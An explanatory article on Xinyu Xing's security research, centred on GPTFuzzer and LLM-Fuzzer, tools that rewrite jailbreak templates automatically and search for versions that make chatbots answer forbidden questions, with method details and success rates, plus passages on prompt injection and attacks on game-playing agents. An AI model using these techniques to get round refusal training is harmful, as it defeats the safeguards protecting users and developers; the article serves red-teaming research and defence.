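# Xinyu Xing and the fuzzing of language models: GPTFuzzer and related work

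## Xinyu Xing's career and how fuzzing works

Xinyu Xing is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who works on the security of software and AI models. AI safety researchers know him mainly for GPTFuzzer, a 2023 paper and tool that he wrote with Jiahao Yu, Xingwei Lin and Zheng Yu. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and users have written many prompts, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Before GPTFuzzer, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which is slow and leaves many possible prompts untried. GPTFuzzer starts from these prompts, rewrites them automatically, tries the new versions on a model and keeps those that work. It is based on fuzzing, which tests ordinary programs by feeding them many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures.

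Xing earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech, in 2015 according to a bibliographic listing under his name, *Xinyu Xing*. The listing also shows Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology among his affiliations and at least 113 papers between 2009 and 2025. Northwestern Engineering lists him as an associate professor of computer science. He also co-founded two companies, Sec3 and B3YOND, according to UChicago CS's announcement of a talk in Chicago, *Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Systems* (2026).

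Much of his research concerns operating-system kernels (the core software that controls memory and hardware) and binary analysis (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). He came to AI security partly through binary analysis, with LEMNA, a 2018 method for explaining the decisions of neural networks that analyse compiled code and malware. He also keeps in contact with working hackers, and Northwestern Engineering's *Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* describes him and his students at three large security meetings, including Black Hat USA.

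### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing goes back to a study that Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So published in 1990. They fed streams of random characters to the standard command-line programs of several versions of Unix, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. They needed to know almost nothing about what each program was for, because a crash is a failure in any program. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an input has exposed a failure. Miller's team did not have to build one, because the operating system reports crashes itself.

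Purely random input has an obvious weakness. Most programs check what they receive and reject nonsense at the door, so random input rarely gets as far as the code behind the check. Modern fuzzers deal with this by starting from valid inputs and by watching which parts of the program each input reaches. The best-known example is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. AFL inserts small counters into a program when it compiles the program. The counters record which branches an input takes, a branch being a jump from one stretch of code to another, such as either outcome of an "if". The branches that a set of inputs has reached make up its code coverage. AFL then runs a loop:

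1. It starts with a pool of seeds, existing inputs from which it will make new ones. A few valid files are enough.
2. It selects a seed from the pool and decides how many new inputs to make from it.
3. It changes the seed with mutation operators, or mutators: rules such as "flip one bit", "replace a byte", "delete a block" or "join the halves of two seeds".
4. It runs the program on each new input and reads the counters.
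5. It saves any input that crashes the program, for an engineer to look at. An input that reaches a new branch goes into the pool as a new seed. The fuzzer throws the rest away and returns to step 2.

A toy file parser illustrates step 5. Suppose a program reads ten-byte picture files. The first four bytes must spell "PIC1", or the program exits. The last four bytes are brightness values, which the program divides by the sixth byte only if the fifth byte is 1. The programmer forgot that the sixth byte might be zero, and dividing by zero crashes the program. A random file triggers the bug only if its first six bytes are exactly right, which has a chance of about 1 in 281 trillion.

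The fuzzer starts from one valid file whose fifth byte is 0 and whose sixth is 5, and the mutator replaces one random byte with a random value. Many of these changes spoil the "PIC1", so the file fails the check. The fuzzer keeps the first such file, because the exit is a branch it had not yet seen, and drops the later ones. Changes to the brightness values reach no new branches. But about once in 2,560 tries, the mutator sets the fifth byte to 1. The program then divides by 5 and finishes normally, but the file has reached the division code for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. From that seed, another one-in-2,560 change sets the sixth byte to 0, and the program crashes. A fuzzer that did not track coverage would have discarded the file with only the fifth byte changed. It would have to get both bytes right at once, and with two random changes per file the odds are about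 1 in 3.3 million.

The choice of which seed to mutate also matters. By the end of this example the pool holds three seeds, and time spent on the file that fails the "PIC1" check is almost entirely wasted. On real programs, with thousands of seeds, poor selection wastes a lot of time. In *EcoFuzz*, Yue, Wang and colleagues criticise AFL for giving too much "energy" (their word for the number of test cases made from a seed) to seeds that follow paths many other inputs already take. Other researchers have worked on the mutators. FairFuzz, for instance, concentrates its changes on bytes linked to rarely executed branches.

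### Machine learning for finding bugs

GPTFuzzer applies a software-testing method to an AI model. Xing's group also does the reverse, using machine learning to test software. That idea was already common enough to support a survey, *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019). The group's main contribution is *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Xing and Jiahao Yu. It starts from the observation that few academic fuzzers consistently beat AFL++, a 2020 successor to AFL. Each new fuzzer rests on assumptions that suit some programs and not others. BandFuzz therefore manages ten existing fuzzers and decides each round which one gets processor time.

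The decision is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far never learns about the others. BandFuzz uses a standard solution, Thompson sampling. It keeps two numbers for each fuzzer, roughly its counts of successes and failures, both starting at 1. These define a probability distribution over how good the fuzzer is. In each round, BandFuzz draws a value from every distribution and runs the fuzzer with the highest draw for about two minutes. A fuzzer with a short record has a wide distribution, so it still runs occasionally. BandFuzz resets the numbers every two hours, because a fuzzer that did well on the easy branches may be useless on those that remain.

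The more original part of BandFuzz is how it measures success. It weights each new branch by how many rounds the fuzzers took to get through it after reaching the code just before it, because simply counting new branches would favour fuzzers that find many trivial ones. If the fuzzers reached the preceding code in round 10 and got through the branch in round 50, the reward is 40. If both happened in the same round, the reward is 0. BandFuzz adds up these rewards, rescales the total to between 0 and 1, and converts it to a success or a failure.

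Shi and colleagues tested BandFuzz and its component fuzzers on 21 programs from FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers. Each fuzzer ran ten times on each program, using one processor core for 24 hours per run. A fuzzer's score on a program is its median coverage as a percentage of the highest coverage recorded on that program. BandFuzz averaged 95.26, narrowly ahead of AFL++ at 94.46. The two were within one point of each other on 15 of the 21 programs, a difference that FuzzBench treats as noise. BandFuzz led clearly on five, and AFL++ won the remaining one by almost 13 points. BandFuzz did better against autofz, an earlier system for sharing time among fuzzers. When both used the same eight fuzzers, BandFuzz achieved 16% more coverage on average.

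An early version of the tool won the fuzzing contest at a workshop in Lisbon in April 2024. In Northwestern Engineering's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis*, Xing called it "tangible evidence that AI can facilitate automatic bug hunting and fixing". The tool's AI is a small statistical learner that needs no training data, and the underlying fuzzers still search for the bugs.

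Xing's group faced a harder test in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, with its health counterpart ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems*, Xing and his colleague Yan Chen led the team 42-b3yond-6ug, which won $2 million in the 2024 semifinal and became one of seven finalists. In the 2025 final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credits.

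The team's system, BugBuster, was mostly a very large fuzzing operation, as a core member who blogs as lkmidas (2025) describes in *Two-year Recap*. Language models drafted patches, assessed bug reports, and wrote small Python scripts that generated seeds, while conventional fuzzers searched for bugs. The design followed from the semifinal, where the system had scored nothing on one or two challenges because it could not build the software. Xing, the team's mentor, then argued for putting testing and stability ahead of novelty. Some members disagreed because, as researchers, they wanted to try new things, but the team went with his view.

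Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final from the competition's records. BugBuster came sixth of seven with 105.0 points, against 392.8 for the winner, Team Atlanta. Yet it had the second-highest score for proving that flaws exist, 70.1 against Team Atlanta's 79.6. It scored low on patches, which carried more points, and Zhang and colleagues trace this to a bug in the software that submitted them. lkmidas had written that the team built its patch-submission component very close to the deadline and struggled to test it. The result is therefore little evidence against Xing's advice, since the team seems to have run out of time to follow it.

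In the same analysis, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary parallel fuzzer by itself on the final's 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. They give several reasons for the gap, including poorer seeds. Another reason, which is also relevant to language models, is that the Java programs often took inputs with richer meaning, such as well-formed XML documents. Random changes to bytes seldom produce a different document that still makes sense.

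Xing's public statements outside his papers are mostly about how AI can help defenders. His 2026 talk in Chicago was about AI agents that do the work of expert security analysts. His known views on the risks of AI itself come from his papers.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict what comes next. At this stage, it will continue a request for help with a crime much as it continues a recipe. To make it refuse, they train it further on examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. They then have people or another model compare alternative answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests.

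Training gives the model a tendency to refuse some requests, and this tendency is spread over billions of numerical weights. Developers may put separate filters around the model, but the model itself contains no line of code that checks a request against a list. Training can cover only a sample of the ways someone might ask, so the tendency to refuse may be weak when a request takes an unusual form.

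A jailbreak is an input that exploits such a weak spot. It can be an image as well as text. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that researchers in Florida made jailbreaks through tiny changes to the pixels of a picture. GPTFuzzer works with jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for a question. The text around the slot might set up a fictional scene or give the model a character to play. A template that works for one forbidden question often works for others, so finding one is more useful to an attacker, and more informative to a tester, than finding a clever wording of a single question.

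Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse the two. It targets products built on a model. The developer of such a product writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's input and tells the model what to do with it, such as translate it into French or summarise an email. In a prompt injection, the input also contains instructions, and the model follows those instead of the developer's. This can happen because the model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the text it should work on.

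The attacker may not be the user. Someone can send an email with instructions buried in it and wait for the victim's assistant to read it. Refusal training does little to stop the assistant from forwarding private messages to a stranger, because forwarding messages is an ordinary request. A jailbreak, by contrast, usually comes from the user and aims to make the model produce content it was trained to refuse. One input can combine both attacks, for example by overriding a system prompt to obtain a forbidden answer.

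Developers look for both kinds of weakness through red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Outside researchers usually have to do this black-box, seeing only the model's inputs and outputs. Fuzzing seems suited to this work because templates can serve as seeds and a program can send prompts continuously. But a chatbot returns fluent text when it fails instead of crashing, so a person or program has to read the text to decide whether the model answered or refused. The fuzzer also has no branch counters to read, so it cannot tell which failed prompts nearly worked.

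## Explaining and attacking neural networks, 2018 to 2025

Before Xing's group tested chatbots, it worked on smaller neural networks that classify files or play games. Like chatbots, these networks are hard to check because nobody can read the reason for an answer from their numerical weights. The group first built a tool that finds which parts of an input led to a particular answer. It later used explanation methods to attack game-playing agents, and then to train them better.

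### LEMNA

By 2018, neural networks could spot malware and analyse compiled code very accurately, but security analysts hesitated to rely on them. Without seeing why a network had flagged a file, an analyst would find it hard to judge whether the decision was sound or to correct it if it was wrong. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method for explaining a single decision by identifying the few features of the input that contributed most to it, such as a byte of code or a property of a PDF file. Xing was the last of the six authors.

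Most earlier explanation methods were designed for images. LIME, a well-known black-box method, makes many altered copies of the input by blanking out random features and has the network classify each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with one weight per feature. The features with the largest weights are the explanation.

Guo and colleagues saw two problems with using a linear formula. It assumes that the network's decision boundary, the border between inputs it classifies one way and the other, is roughly straight near the input, but in complex networks the boundary often bends. It also treats features as independent, even though the meaning of a byte of code depends on the bytes around it. A roughly correct highlight is good enough for a photograph, but in compiled code, highlighting one wrong byte can seriously mislead the analyst.

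LEMNA also works from altered copies, but it replaces the single linear formula with a mixture regression model, which combines several:

y = Σₖ πₖ(βₖ · x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, K

Here x is an altered copy, written as a list of M feature values, and y is the network's output for it. K is the number of linear formulas. βₖ is the list of M weights in formula k, so βₖ · x is a weighted sum of the features. εₖ is a normally distributed random error, and πₖ is the share of formula k in the mixture. The mixture uses several linear formulas because a single one cannot follow a bent boundary.

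To deal with neighbouring features, LEMNA adds a constraint called the fused lasso to each formula:

|βₖ,₂ − βₖ,₁| + |βₖ,₃ − βₖ,₂| + … + |βₖ,M − βₖ,M₋₁| ≤ S

The left side sums the differences between the weights of adjacent features. A small limit S forces neighbours to have almost equal weights, so the bytes of an instruction count as a group. A large S effectively removes the constraint. Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for code and to 10,000 for PDF files, whose features are fairly independent.

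They fit the model by expectation maximisation, which assigns the altered copies to the formulas that fit them, refits each formula to its own copies, and repeats until little changes. The explanation comes from the largest weights in the formula that best matches the boundary near the original input. One explanation took about ten seconds with 500 copies and six formulas. Like GPTFuzzer later, LEMNA needs only black-box access.

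The team tried LEMNA on two tasks. The first was finding where functions start in a compiled program, a long run of bytes with no labels between functions. For this they trained four recurrent networks, which read sequences, on 2,200 programs compiled at four optimisation levels. The second was detecting malicious PDFs, with a simpler network that used 135 features of about 10,000 files. All five networks were at least 98.6% accurate.

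To check the explanations, Guo and colleagues first compared the outputs of the fitted model with those of the real network. LEMNA's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between the two probabilities, was between 0.010 and 0.020 on code and 0.026 on PDFs. LIME's was between 0.153 and 0.178 on code and 0.118 on PDFs. They then tested the chosen features directly:

- They blanked the top five features of a code sequence of up to 200 bytes. The networks then kept their original answer in at most 25% of cases.
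- They copied the top five features of one PDF into a file of the opposite class. In 75% of cases the network changed its answer for that file.
- They kept only the top five features and filled in the rest at random. The network still gave its original answer 85% to 90% of the time.

LIME did worse on all three tests, and on PDFs it was no better than choosing features at random.

The explanations also made sense to people who analyse code. Compilers often insert padding before a function, and LEMNA found that the networks relied on this padding. This reliance explained some of their mistakes, because compilers sometimes put the same padding in the middle of a function. To repair such errors, the team made copies of each misclassified input, replaced the five most misleading features with random values, and retrained the network with the copies added. Total errors across the five networks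 fell from 486 to 242. The team seems to have made the copies from the same errors it then counted, so the gain on unseen files may be smaller.

Guo and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could use LEMNA to look for a network's weaknesses. They defended LEMNA by comparing it to fuzzing, which hackers also use but which has greatly helped software makers find and fix flaws before release.

A later comparison was much less favourable to LEMNA. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested six methods on four security networks, including a PDF classifier rebuilt from the LEMNA paper. They removed the features each method ranked highest, one by one, and measured how quickly the network's score for its original answer fell. On their scale, where lower is better, LEMNA averaged 0.702, LIME 0.582 and integrated gradients 0.431.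 Integrated gradients is a white-box method, meaning it uses the network's weights. It calculates how the output changes as each feature moves from a baseline, such as zero, to its actual value.

LEMNA also tended to mark too many features as relevant, which Warnecke and colleagues trace partly to the fused lasso. For one malicious Android app, it marked 2,048 features, against 14 for another white-box method, layer-wise relevance propagation. Because the altered copies are random, repeated runs on the same input gave different explanations. The top features overlapped by only 29% on average, and LIME's by 35%. LEMNA took three minutes per explanation on average, and about an hour for the largest app. Warnecke and colleagues recommend the two white-box methods, or LIME when the weights are unavailable.

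Warnecke and colleagues' result for LIME contradicts the LEMNA paper. LIME beat LEMNA on all four networks, including the PDF classifier, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear formulas instead of six. That setting may not matter much, since Guo and colleagues reported almost the same results with four as with six. Which of the two black-box methods performs better may depend on how each team implemented them. The evidence for white-box methods is stronger, because integrated gradients clearly beat both on three networks and matched LIME on the fourth. But outside testers of a commercial chatbot can rarely use white-box methods.

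### Adversarial policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. In the systems that Xing's group attacked, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

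Early attacks on such agents altered their observations, for example by changing pixels in a game's image. Doing this to an online game would mean breaking into its server. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used a more practical attack, in which the attacker plays against the agent. The victim observes its opponent, so strange movements by the opponent can lead the victim to act badly. The attacker trains this opponent, called the adversary, to win while the victim's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues used a standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It makes actions that earned more than expected more likely, but limits how far the policy can move in each update.

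PPO is not designed to look for an opponent's weaknesses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a term to its objective. Xing was a co-author. In simplified form, the adversary maximises:

L(PPO) + λ(‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖)

L(PPO) is the standard PPO objective. The symbols a and o stand for the victim's next action and observation in a recorded game, and â and ô stand for what they would be if the adversary acted differently. Double bars denote the size of a difference. The new term is therefore large when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does.

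Wu and colleagues set the weight λ at each step with an explanation method that estimates how much the victim's action depends, at that moment, on the features that describe the adversary. The more it depends on them, the larger λ becomes. The attacker does not have the victim's network, so Wu and colleagues trained one substitute network to imitate the victim's policy and another to predict the victim's next observation. To train them, the attacker must know what the victim observes and does. They consider this realistic because both players share the same game, but admit that the attack would be harder without that knowledge.

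Wu and colleagues tested the method on two games. In You Shall Not Pass, one simulated robot tries to run past another, and the adversary plays the blocker. The adversary won about 60% of these games and all of its games of Pong, compared with 50% and 90% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues replaced the explanations with random values, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 40%, so the explanations helped. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Gleave and colleagues had reported an adversary that won 87% of its games of You Shall Not Pass. Wu and colleagues got only about 50% from that method, averaged over eight starting conditions, and believe the choice of starting conditions explains the gap.

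Both attacks also have trouble with games that are not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, the reward can also depend on things such as the resources a player has collected. An adversary can therefore increase its own reward without doing the victim much harm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, again with Xing, maximised the difference between the two players' prospects instead:

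J = V(adversary) − V(victim)

Each V is the expected discounted sum of that player's future rewards. Because the victim's policy is fixed, both values depend only on the adversary's policy. The attacker can therefore estimate the victim's value without seeing the victim's observations, but must know the victim's rewards. Guo and colleagues derived a lower bound for J that equals J at the current policy, so an update that raises the bound cannot reduce J. The algorithm they ran approximates this bound with PPO's limits on policy changes.

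They tried the attack on StarCraft II and four contests between simulated robots. In StarCraft II, the adversary's win rate peaked at 98%, compared with 31% for the earlier method. The table shows the percentage of test matches that the victim won or drew. An ordinary agent here is one not trained to exploit the victim.

| Game | Against the adversary of Gleave and colleagues | Against the adversary of Guo and colleagues | Against the adversary of Guo and colleagues, after retraining | Against an ordinary agent, before and after retraining |
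|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 45 | 14 | 68 | 14, 15 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 26 | 93 | 60, 59 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 53 | 90 | 87, 92 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 86 | 98 | 55, 59 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 2 | 89 | 47, 87 |

In every game, the new adversary beat the victim more often than the old one did. But in Kick And Defend, a penalty shootout, the victim did just as badly against an ordinary agent. In Sumo Ants, where robots try to push each other out of a ring, the victim did worse against an ordinary agent than against either adversary. The attack clearly outperformed ordinary play only in the other three games.

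In Sumo Ants, the new adversary learned to jump out of the ring before touching the victim, which counts as a draw. A winner gets 1,000 points and a loser −1,000, but in a draw both players get −1,000. An adversary trained only on its own reward therefore gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw, but one trained on the difference between its reward and the victim's raises its score from −2,000 to 0.

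Guo and colleagues also hid the adversary from the victim by setting the relevant observations to zero. The victim's share of games won or drawn rose from 14% to 94% in Kick And Defend and from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass. In those games, the victim had lost mainly because of what it observed of the adversary. Hiding the adversary made almost no difference in Sumo Ants, and in StarCraft II it raised the share only from 2% to 24%.

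Retraining helped the victims, but the results depended on which opponents they trained against. Wu and colleagues retrained their victims only on games against the adversary. The victims then beat it more than 95% of the time, but against an ordinary agent they won only 16% of their games of You Shall Not Pass and 41% of their games of Pong. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training also needed ordinary games. Guo and colleagues mixed the two kinds, and their victims kept or improved their results against ordinary agents. The strength of the adversary used in training also mattered. A StarCraft II victim retrained against the older attack avoided defeat in only 4% of games against the new one.

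These tests used adversaries trained before the victims were retrained. In the game You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues had found that retraining cut an adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, and these won at least as often as the original had, which showed that retraining had fixed the weakness one adversary exploited but left others.

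### Training on critical steps

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), again including Xing, tried to find the steps that decide an episode, which is one complete run of a game or task. An agent's win rate doesn't show where in a game it went wrong, and earlier explanation methods could show why it chose a particular move but not how much the move affected the result.

EDGE learns to predict an agent's final reward from a record of the episode. It combines a Gaussian process, which predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones, with a predictor that people can interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes EDGE's output as a set of important time steps. In Pong, for example, it picks out the moments that mattered most to the final score. Guo and colleagues confirmed that these explanations were accurate on Atari games and simulated robots, and used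 them to find weaknesses in policies, correct errors and defend against adversarial attacks.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, including Xing and Jiahao Yu, 2024) used critical steps to improve training. Training often reaches a plateau, where more practice brings little improvement. Suppose a simulated robot walks well until it comes to a ledge, where it usually falls. If every episode starts at the beginning of the course, the robot spends most of its practice on walking, which it can already do.

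RICE first uses a redesigned version of StateMask, the group's earlier explanation method, to identify the time steps that contribute most to success or failure. It then resumes training, starting some episodes from the usual positions and others from these critical states. In the example, the robot would often start at the ledge, but some episodes would still start from the usual positions because the robot still has to walk to the ledge. A fuzzer does something similar when it keeps a file that has passed a difficult check and makes new inputs from it.

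Cheng and colleagues report that RICE improved agents more than the other refining methods in their comparison, and they support the method with a theoretical guarantee. RICE requires an environment that can return to a saved state, which is easy in most simulators but usually difficult with a physical robot. One application they discuss is an agent that modifies malware. They argue that the modified samples can help defenders train better detectors, much as the LEMNA paper defended its own tool by pointing to fuzzing.

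*GPO* (2025) applies the idea of critical steps to language models. A model's written solution to a problem is also a sequence of steps, and one bad step can make the later ones wrong. GPO identifies the critical steps in a model's generated text and uses them to improve the model's reasoning. It raised performance on seven reasoning datasets when combined with five existing training algorithms. In a user study, the steps it identified agreed well with people's judgments of where reasoning had gone wrong.

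GPO is fairly close to RICE. Both methods find the steps that decide the outcome and use them to direct training, and both papers acknowledge two of the same grants from the US National Science Foundation. Unlike the adversarial policies, GPO is meant to improve a model's reasoning, not to expose its faults. It also doesn't need a simulator, which RICE does, because a language model can return to an earlier point in its answer if it is given the question and the text up to that point.

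## GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer, 2023 to 2024

GPTFuzzer grew out of an observation about model updates. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried a jailbreak template on two versions of GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The template worked on the March 2023 version but not on the June one. When they added text to the beginning of the template, it worked on both.

They also tested 77 templates that people had shared online, each with the same 100 forbidden questions. On the March version, about 52 of the 77 templates worked for an average question. On the June version, only 22 did, and the success rates of seven templates had fallen by more than 90 percentage points. OpenAI's update had helped, but each question still had at least one template that worked. Yu and colleagues argued that people cannot write new templates fast enough to test every update, so a program should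 produce the variations.

A fuzzer does this for ordinary programs, but the method doesn't carry over directly to language models. A chatbot produces no crashes or branch counts, so the fuzzer has no way to detect whether an input succeeded. Random changes to bytes turn prose into gibberish. Standard methods of seed selection also tend to keep choosing descendants of the same few successful templates. Yu and colleagues replaced the oracle, which judges success, as well as the mutators and the seed selection.

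### The oracle

GPTFuzzer's oracle is a version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, that Yu and colleagues trained to label a chatbot's response as either a jailbreak or a refusal. For training data, they combined the 77 templates with the 100 questions, sent the resulting 7,700 prompts to GPT-3.5 and labelled the responses by hand. Yu, Lin and colleagues report in *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, that this took four researchers about three days. The four discussed unclear cases and voted on them.

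Many responses fall between a plain refusal and full compliance. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the chatbot played the character assigned by the template but withheld the forbidden content. They counted it as a jailbreak if the chatbot gave the content along with a warning.

They held back the responses to 20 of the questions to test the oracle. It labelled 96.16% of these correctly, finding 94% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 2.7% of the refusals. GPT-4 was 92% accurate and took almost an hour and a half, compared with 37 seconds for RoBERTa. Searching for stock refusal phrases was 71% accurate. OpenAI's moderation filter caught only 13% of the jailbreaks, possibly because instructions for a crime don't have to contain offensive words.

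The 96.16% applies only to GPT-3.5's responses to the original 77 templates. The fuzzer also uses the oracle to judge other models' responses to new templates, where it may do worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in the notes to their code that some of their labels are wrong and that the oracle works poorly on some questions and in other languages.

Even rare false alarms matter when a fuzzer tries hundreds of prompts and keeps whatever the oracle approves. At a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a model that refused every prompt would appear to fail on about one in 37. The rate must have been far lower on the main target, Meta's small open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat, because in one experiment 25 questions were each tried with 500 prompts and the oracle approved none of the responses.

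When jailbreaks are uncommon, a judge can also be highly accurate even though many of the responses it flags are false alarms. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several automatic judges with human labels on a set of ambiguous responses. One judge, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not jailbreaks.

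### The mutators

To keep the prose readable, GPTFuzzer has GPT-3.5 do the rewriting. It chooses among five mutators:

- Generate produces a template in the same style with a different story.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds sentences to the beginning of a template.
- Shorten condenses a template.
- Rephrase rewords every sentence but keeps the meaning.

GPT-3.5 picks its words partly at random, so the same mutator can turn one seed into many different templates. The Expand mutator adds text only at the beginning because GPT-3.5 could not reliably insert it elsewhere. When the researchers graded samples from 0 to 3, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.60 for adding text at the beginning and 0.23 for inserting text into the template. GPT-4 scored 1.96 on insertion but took almost three times as long on the whole set of samples.

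The mutators rewrite the template but leave the forbidden question unchanged. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could therefore block some of the prompts by searching for keywords.

### MCTS-Explore

The seed-selection method, MCTS-Explore, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in programs that play board games. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the human-written templates directly below an empty root. Each successful new template becomes a child of the seed it came from.

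A new template's reward is the share of the test questions for which it works. If it works for 18 out of 20, the reward is 0.9. The fuzzer credits this reward to the seed that produced the template and to all of that seed's ancestors. To choose the next seed, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score:

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

r̄ is the average reward credited to the child, n is the number of visits to the child, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours templates it has rarely tried.

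Suppose c is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A child with an average reward of 0.5 and 9 visits scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 20 / 10), or about 1.27. Another child has an average of only 0.2 but has had just 3 visits, so it scores 0.2 + √(2 ln 20 / 4), or about 1.42. The fuzzer chooses the second child, because three visits are too few to show that it is worse. (The formula in the 2024 paper is slightly different, without c or the added 1.)

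Ordinary tree search can still spend most of its time on one successful family of templates. MCTS-Explore therefore reduces rewards that come from deep in the tree. Whenever a new template works at all, the fuzzer replaces its reward with:

max(reward − 0.1 × path length, 0.2)

The path length counts every node from the root to the chosen seed, including the root. A human-written template has a path length of 2, so a reward of 0.6 becomes 0.4. After three generations of rewriting, the path length is 5. The same reward would fall to 0.1, so the minimum of 0.2 applies. This minimum ensures that a successful template always receives some reward.

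The second change lets MCTS-Explore select templates that already have children. Ordinary tree search always continues down to one without children, so it would stop using a good template after that template's first success. MCTS-Explore has a 0.1 chance of stopping at each template it reaches on the way down. For a path of length 5, it stops early about 27% of the time and rewrites one of the ancestors.

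### GPTFuzzer's results

Yu and colleagues concentrated on Llama-2-7B-Chat because the human-written templates already worked well on the other models. The best template had a success rate of 99% on both GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model. On Llama-2, the best reached only 20%, and 47 of the 77 templates failed on every question.

They tested Llama-2 in two ways. In the first, the fuzzer attacked one question at a time, with up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed. In the second, it looked for templates that worked across all 100 questions, with 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 new templates on every question. They repeated both tests with different sets of starting seeds.

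| Starting seeds | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries per question | Top-1 ASR, 100 questions | Top-5 ASR, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates, without fuzzing | 0 | – | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

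In the last row, templates that had failed on every question became effective after rewriting, which supports the original observation about updates. The differences between the seed sets are less reliable, because the paper gives one result for each without a measure of chance variation. The 47 failed templates had a higher top-5 rate than the full set that contained them, which may be due to chance.

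MCTS-Explore probably contributed little to the single-question results, which are better explained by the rewriting and the repeated attempts. Each run ended at the first success. If every question began with a fresh pool, all rewards before that point were zero and no new template had joined the tree, so the scoring formula picked the seed with the fewest visits.

Yu and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, both in the paper's abstract and on their project page. For Llama-2, this is a top-5 rate, which counts a question as a success if any of five templates works. The best single template reached 60%. They chose the five templates for their success on the same 100 questions used to calculate the rate. Some of the templates may have suited those particular questions, so the rate on new ones could be lower.

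In a separate test of transfer, Yu and colleagues first ran the fuzzer against GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, and kept a template only if it worked at least once on each. They then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and on models that they had not used in the search. The top-5 ASR was about 95% on Google's PaLM 2, 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2, 61% on Google's Bard and just over 60% on GPT-4. It was about 80% on the largest Llama-2 model, which is better evidence of success against Llama-2 than the headline figure.

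On the commercial models, the human-written templates came second, ahead of GCG, a white-box attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Masterkey, an earlier method that asks a chatbot to rewrite a template without feedback on what works, did about as well as the human-written templates. Rewriting therefore seems to add little unless a search keeps the versions that succeed.

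### What LLM-Fuzzer changed

The 2024 paper kept the method but tested it more strictly. Yu and colleagues chose 100 questions for which all 77 human-written templates had failed against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and a newer version of GPT-3.5, so any success would have to come from the fuzzer. They trained the oracle on a different set of 100 questions, whereas the 2023 paper had used the same questions for training and fuzzing. They also ran each experiment five times.

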